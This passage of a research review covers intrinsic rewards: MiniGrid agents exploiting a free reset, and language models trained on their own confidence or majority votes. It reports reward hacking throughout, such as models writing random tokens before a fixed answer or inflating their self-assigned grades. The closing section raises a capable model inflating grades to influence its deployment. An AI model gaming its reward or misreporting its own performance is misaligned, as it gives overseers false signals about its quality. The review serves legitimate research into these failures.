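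The evolved reward was no more resistant to tampering. With a free reset in DoorKey, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Average success was also below the 0.286 for agents with no intrinsic reward, though those runs used different random seeds. All four weights were positive, so a reset at the start gave 0.64, the most intrinsic reward any episode could yield. Agents averaged 0.637 in intrinsic reward with the reset and 0.592 without it. Agents with the reset therefore gained less than 0.05 in intrinsic reward and lost most of the task reward, so this too looks like a failure of the learner.

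Both studies come from one author and use small MiniGrid tasks with one learning algorithm, PPO, in nearly the same configuration. Metoyer did not vary the PPO setting that encourages varied actions, which could matter a lot because the failing policies were almost random. In his first study, the detector also missed door changes throughout the first episode of each parallel environment. The collapse in the second study, which used a corrected detector, makes it unlikely that this flaw caused the original result.

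The broader problem is that the experimenter made the exploit easy to trigger. The reset was always available, and a random agent would use it about once every seven steps. If it had required twenty correct actions in a row, an untrained agent would almost never have triggered it, and a trained one would have had little reason to look for it. The experiments therefore show how an easy shortcut can disrupt learning, but not that agents will seek out a hidden one. The closest result that Metoyer knows of is from Çağatan and Zhao, who trained language-model agents in text versions of safety gridworlds. Their agents also locked into locally rewarding behaviour before finding anything better, but in one task the exploit did score higher on the training reward.

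The search could not have selected against the reset, because no candidate was ever exposed to it. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the environments in which a search compares rewards. He has not tested whether this would produce a reward that survives the reset, and it would not protect against exploits the designer did not foresee.

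## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Metoyer's agents could fake their needs only because he had given them an action for it. A language model rewarded for its own confidence doesn't need such an action, because almost any training changes how confident it is.

A language model writes one token at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy. To teach a model to reason, researchers usually give it problems with known answers and a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

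Rewarding a model for correct answers works only where someone can check them. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that mathematics problems need experts to write solutions, while programming problems need thorough tests and a place to run the code. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable answers will become harder to get as models match or surpass human experts. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so their confidence might replace a checked answer.

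### Measuring confidence

Suppose an answer has n tokens, and let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the token at position t. The entropy reward is the average entropy with a minus sign:

r_int = −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ)

It is highest when the model is certain of every token, so it gives the model the opposite incentive to the rewards for varied activity. Self-certainty, the reward in Zhao and colleagues' method Intuitor, measures how far the probabilities are from treating every token alike. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

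r_int = −(1/n) Σₜ (1/V) Σⱼ log₂(V·pₜ(j))

where j runs over the vocabulary. The two measures usually agree, but they can differ, as a vocabulary of four tokens shows:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 2.99 bits |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 1.00 bits | 5.14 bits |

In the last row, the model gives two tokens about equal probability and the other two almost none. Its self-certainty is higher than in the second row, where one token has most of the probability, because the formula depends heavily on how small the smallest probabilities are.

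The third measure compares whole answers. The model answers the same problem several times, and the most common final answer serves as the correct one:

r_int = 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winner often needs only more votes than any other answer.

### Full reward for answering "0"

Suppose a model answers each problem eight times. If six answers agree, those six earn 1 and the other two earn 0, for an average of 0.75. A model that answers "0" to every question earns the full reward of 1, because its eight answers always agree. If it writes "0" with probability 1, its entropy is zero, so it also gets the best possible score on the entropy reward. This is equivalent to an agent avoiding surprise by staying in a dark room.

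A model that solves every problem correctly every time would earn the same reward as one that always writes "0", but always writing "0" is much easier to learn. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about majority votes.

### Early gains

In short training runs, confidence can work almost as well as checked answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems it then solved:

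| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty scored within a few points of models rewarded for checked answers in mathematics, and did better on programming, which the training had not covered. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole answer and not just the final result. But some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school arithmetic, but it produced repetitive text before training.

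Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, looked more closely at where the gains come from. They trained several models on the same 7,500 problems and measured accuracy on MATH500 as training went on:

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Entropy | 52.4% | 54.0% | Collapsed | Collapsed |
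| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

Most models improved at first, and several then declined. The instruction-tuned model, which had already learned to follow directions, got worse from the start.

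The researchers also counted Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on MATH500 with and without the required format. Correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps, but the total number of correct answers fell slightly, from 291 to 289. The model had learned to present its answers properly, not to find more of them. By step 40, the total had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give the total as 235, but the separate counts in their table add up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so they seem to have swapped the two totals.)

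One problem, finding the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, shows both stages. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of entropy training, it gave the answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the x terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a shift from too little confidence to too much. Under self-certainty training, words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became more than a third less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B's answers. The drop in these words can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because in Qwen3-4B their frequency hardly changed between steps 20 and 40, while accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.2%.

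### What happens in longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers per problem. When the training problems came from DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult mathematics problems, the model's average accuracy on three other tests roughly doubled. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on checked answers.

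Accuracy then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The vote depends only on the final answer, so the nonsense before it did not lower the reward. This is a clear case of reward hacking, unlike the failures of Metoyer's agents.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO. The form of the collapse depended on the formula:

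- One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, and the answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
- Two entropy-based rewards averaged over the tokens, and the answers became repetitive. If an answer averages 0.5 bits per token, doubling its length with a phrase the model is certain to repeat lowers the average to 0.25.
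- Self-certainty and majority votes declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

Changing the batch size, the number of sampled answers and other settings affected when the collapse happened but rarely prevented it. With the most stable settings the researchers tried, it happened after about 1,000 steps.

Average self-certainty can also hide where an answer goes wrong. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that late in Intuitor training, self-certainty varied more from token to token within an answer than under the paper's own method. In one example, the average rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last, where the model checked its work repeatedly and still got the answer wrong.

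### Sharpening what the model already believes

The leading explanation is that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to answer. He and colleagues work this out for majority votes. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let c be the weight on a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If the model trained until it had fully adapted to the vote, the new probability would be

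p′ = p·e^(1/c) / (p·e^(1/c) + 1 − p)

With c = 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if the most common answer never changes and every update raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result and concludes that reward hacking follows whenever the most likely answer is wrong.

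Experiments on single problems fit this account. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy-based reward. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the collapse, however. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven problems out of ten. On each of the other three, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20%. Its average accuracy is 48%. If every problem settled on its most common answer, accuracy would rise to 70% and stay there. It could then fall only if the correct answer stopped being the most common one on some of the seven problems, which the proof assumes won't happen. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction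 Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this stage, in which the correct answer loses its majority and the model starts being rewarded for a wrong one.

The likely cause is that all the problems share one network, so training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps, performance stayed stable, but with 512 or more the model began to hack the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model's answers to each problem in a small set soon agree, after which it has nothing more to learn from the reward. On a large set, the model keeps encountering new problems, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes an easy way to make its answers agree.

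These effects can also help. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on two other tests. The model can't have been learning correct answers from those votes. It may have been learning to present its answers better, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, but He and colleagues don't test this.

The success of small sets suggests a use for majority votes. *TTRL* (2025) trains a model on a test's problems, without their answers, just before the model takes the test. He et al. found that training remained stable on a 40-problem test. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse on a 30-problem test, but the gain was limited compared with taking a majority vote from the untrained model.

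### Which models benefit

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions from work by Agarwal and colleagues for confidence rewards to work. The model must already assign a useful share of its probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. The Qwen models they tested improved with these rewards in mathematics and science, which the models' earlier training had covered well, but the Llama models did not. A Llama model did improve after further training on mathematics and on worked examples of reasoning.

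Researchers disagree about whether a model's starting entropy predicts success. Zhang and colleagues blended a base model with its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, and the blends with higher entropy improved more. He and colleagues found that base models had higher entropy than versions trained further, yet collapsed sooner. Both findings could be true if an uncertain model has more to gain at first but less correct knowledge to keep it stable.

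He et al. propose testing a model before full training by measuring how long it takes to collapse when trained on majority votes. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on checked answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say it needs no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the vote's rewards with those that correct answers would earn, so the test does need them.

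### Stopping in time and checking the vote

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also near its peak at that point. A designer therefore still needs a few problems with known answers.

Their second remedy takes the vote once, before training begins, and keeps those answers as fixed targets, even if some are wrong. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with continually updated votes. Answering "0" to everything no longer works, because it earns a reward only on problems where the original vote was 0.

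Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, judging difficulty either by known answers or by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other. This prevented reward hacking for three passes over the data and gave results comparable to training on the full set with checked answers. Agreement can mislead as a measure of difficulty once training has begun, because a model that answers "0" to everything makes every problem look easy.

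The same difficulty affects methods that monitor for failure without known answers. For each problem, the "extinction window" paper tracks the share of answers that match the most common one and how often the most common answer has changed recently. Frequent changes may be a sign that a correct answer is losing its lead. But once the model has settled on a wrong answer, both measures look the same as they would for a problem it had solved.

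An outside check avoids this problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. Shafayat and colleagues suggest mixing checked answers into the training, but they don't test this. The survey describes methods that keep a reward for correct answers and use entropy only to steady or focus the training. Akbari and colleagues likewise added their intrinsic-information reward to a reward for correct answers.

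### Models that grade themselves

A designer can ask the model whether its answer is right instead of inferring confidence from probabilities. He et al. tried this on Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The model's judgments became less reliable around step 200, as it began to exploit its own checking. Their reliability then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising.

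Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, show how this can go wrong. They first give a formal condition under which tampering is always better than doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and three things must hold:

1. One action, such as awarding oneself the top grade, always has an expected reward of 1.
2. No honest attempt at the task has an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.
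3. The tampering action is available in every state.

After either choice, future rewards are worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that keeps tampering gets exactly that. Tampering now is therefore better by at least 1 − r_task, whatever the discount factor. If honest work earns at most 0.8, the advantage is at least 0.2. The condition concerns the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tamper.

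To test whether models do learn this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

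When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the external score was the reward, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous and honest work seldom scores well. Tampering didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75.

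When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation on summaries fell to about 0.55, and it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Because both arrangements used the same grading prompt, the difference comes from giving the model control of its reward. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence, but the scale may also contribute. The external score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score poorly even if a fair reader would grade it highly. The training also didn't reward accurate grades more than inflated ones.

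The contrast with Countdown may arise because the model can check a sum more easily than the quality of a summary. Africa and Ting also trained their models directly on both the grades and the answers, so each generous grade made the next one more likely. They tested only two fairly small models and one simple way of tampering. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, if it understood that people would use them to decide whether to deploy it.
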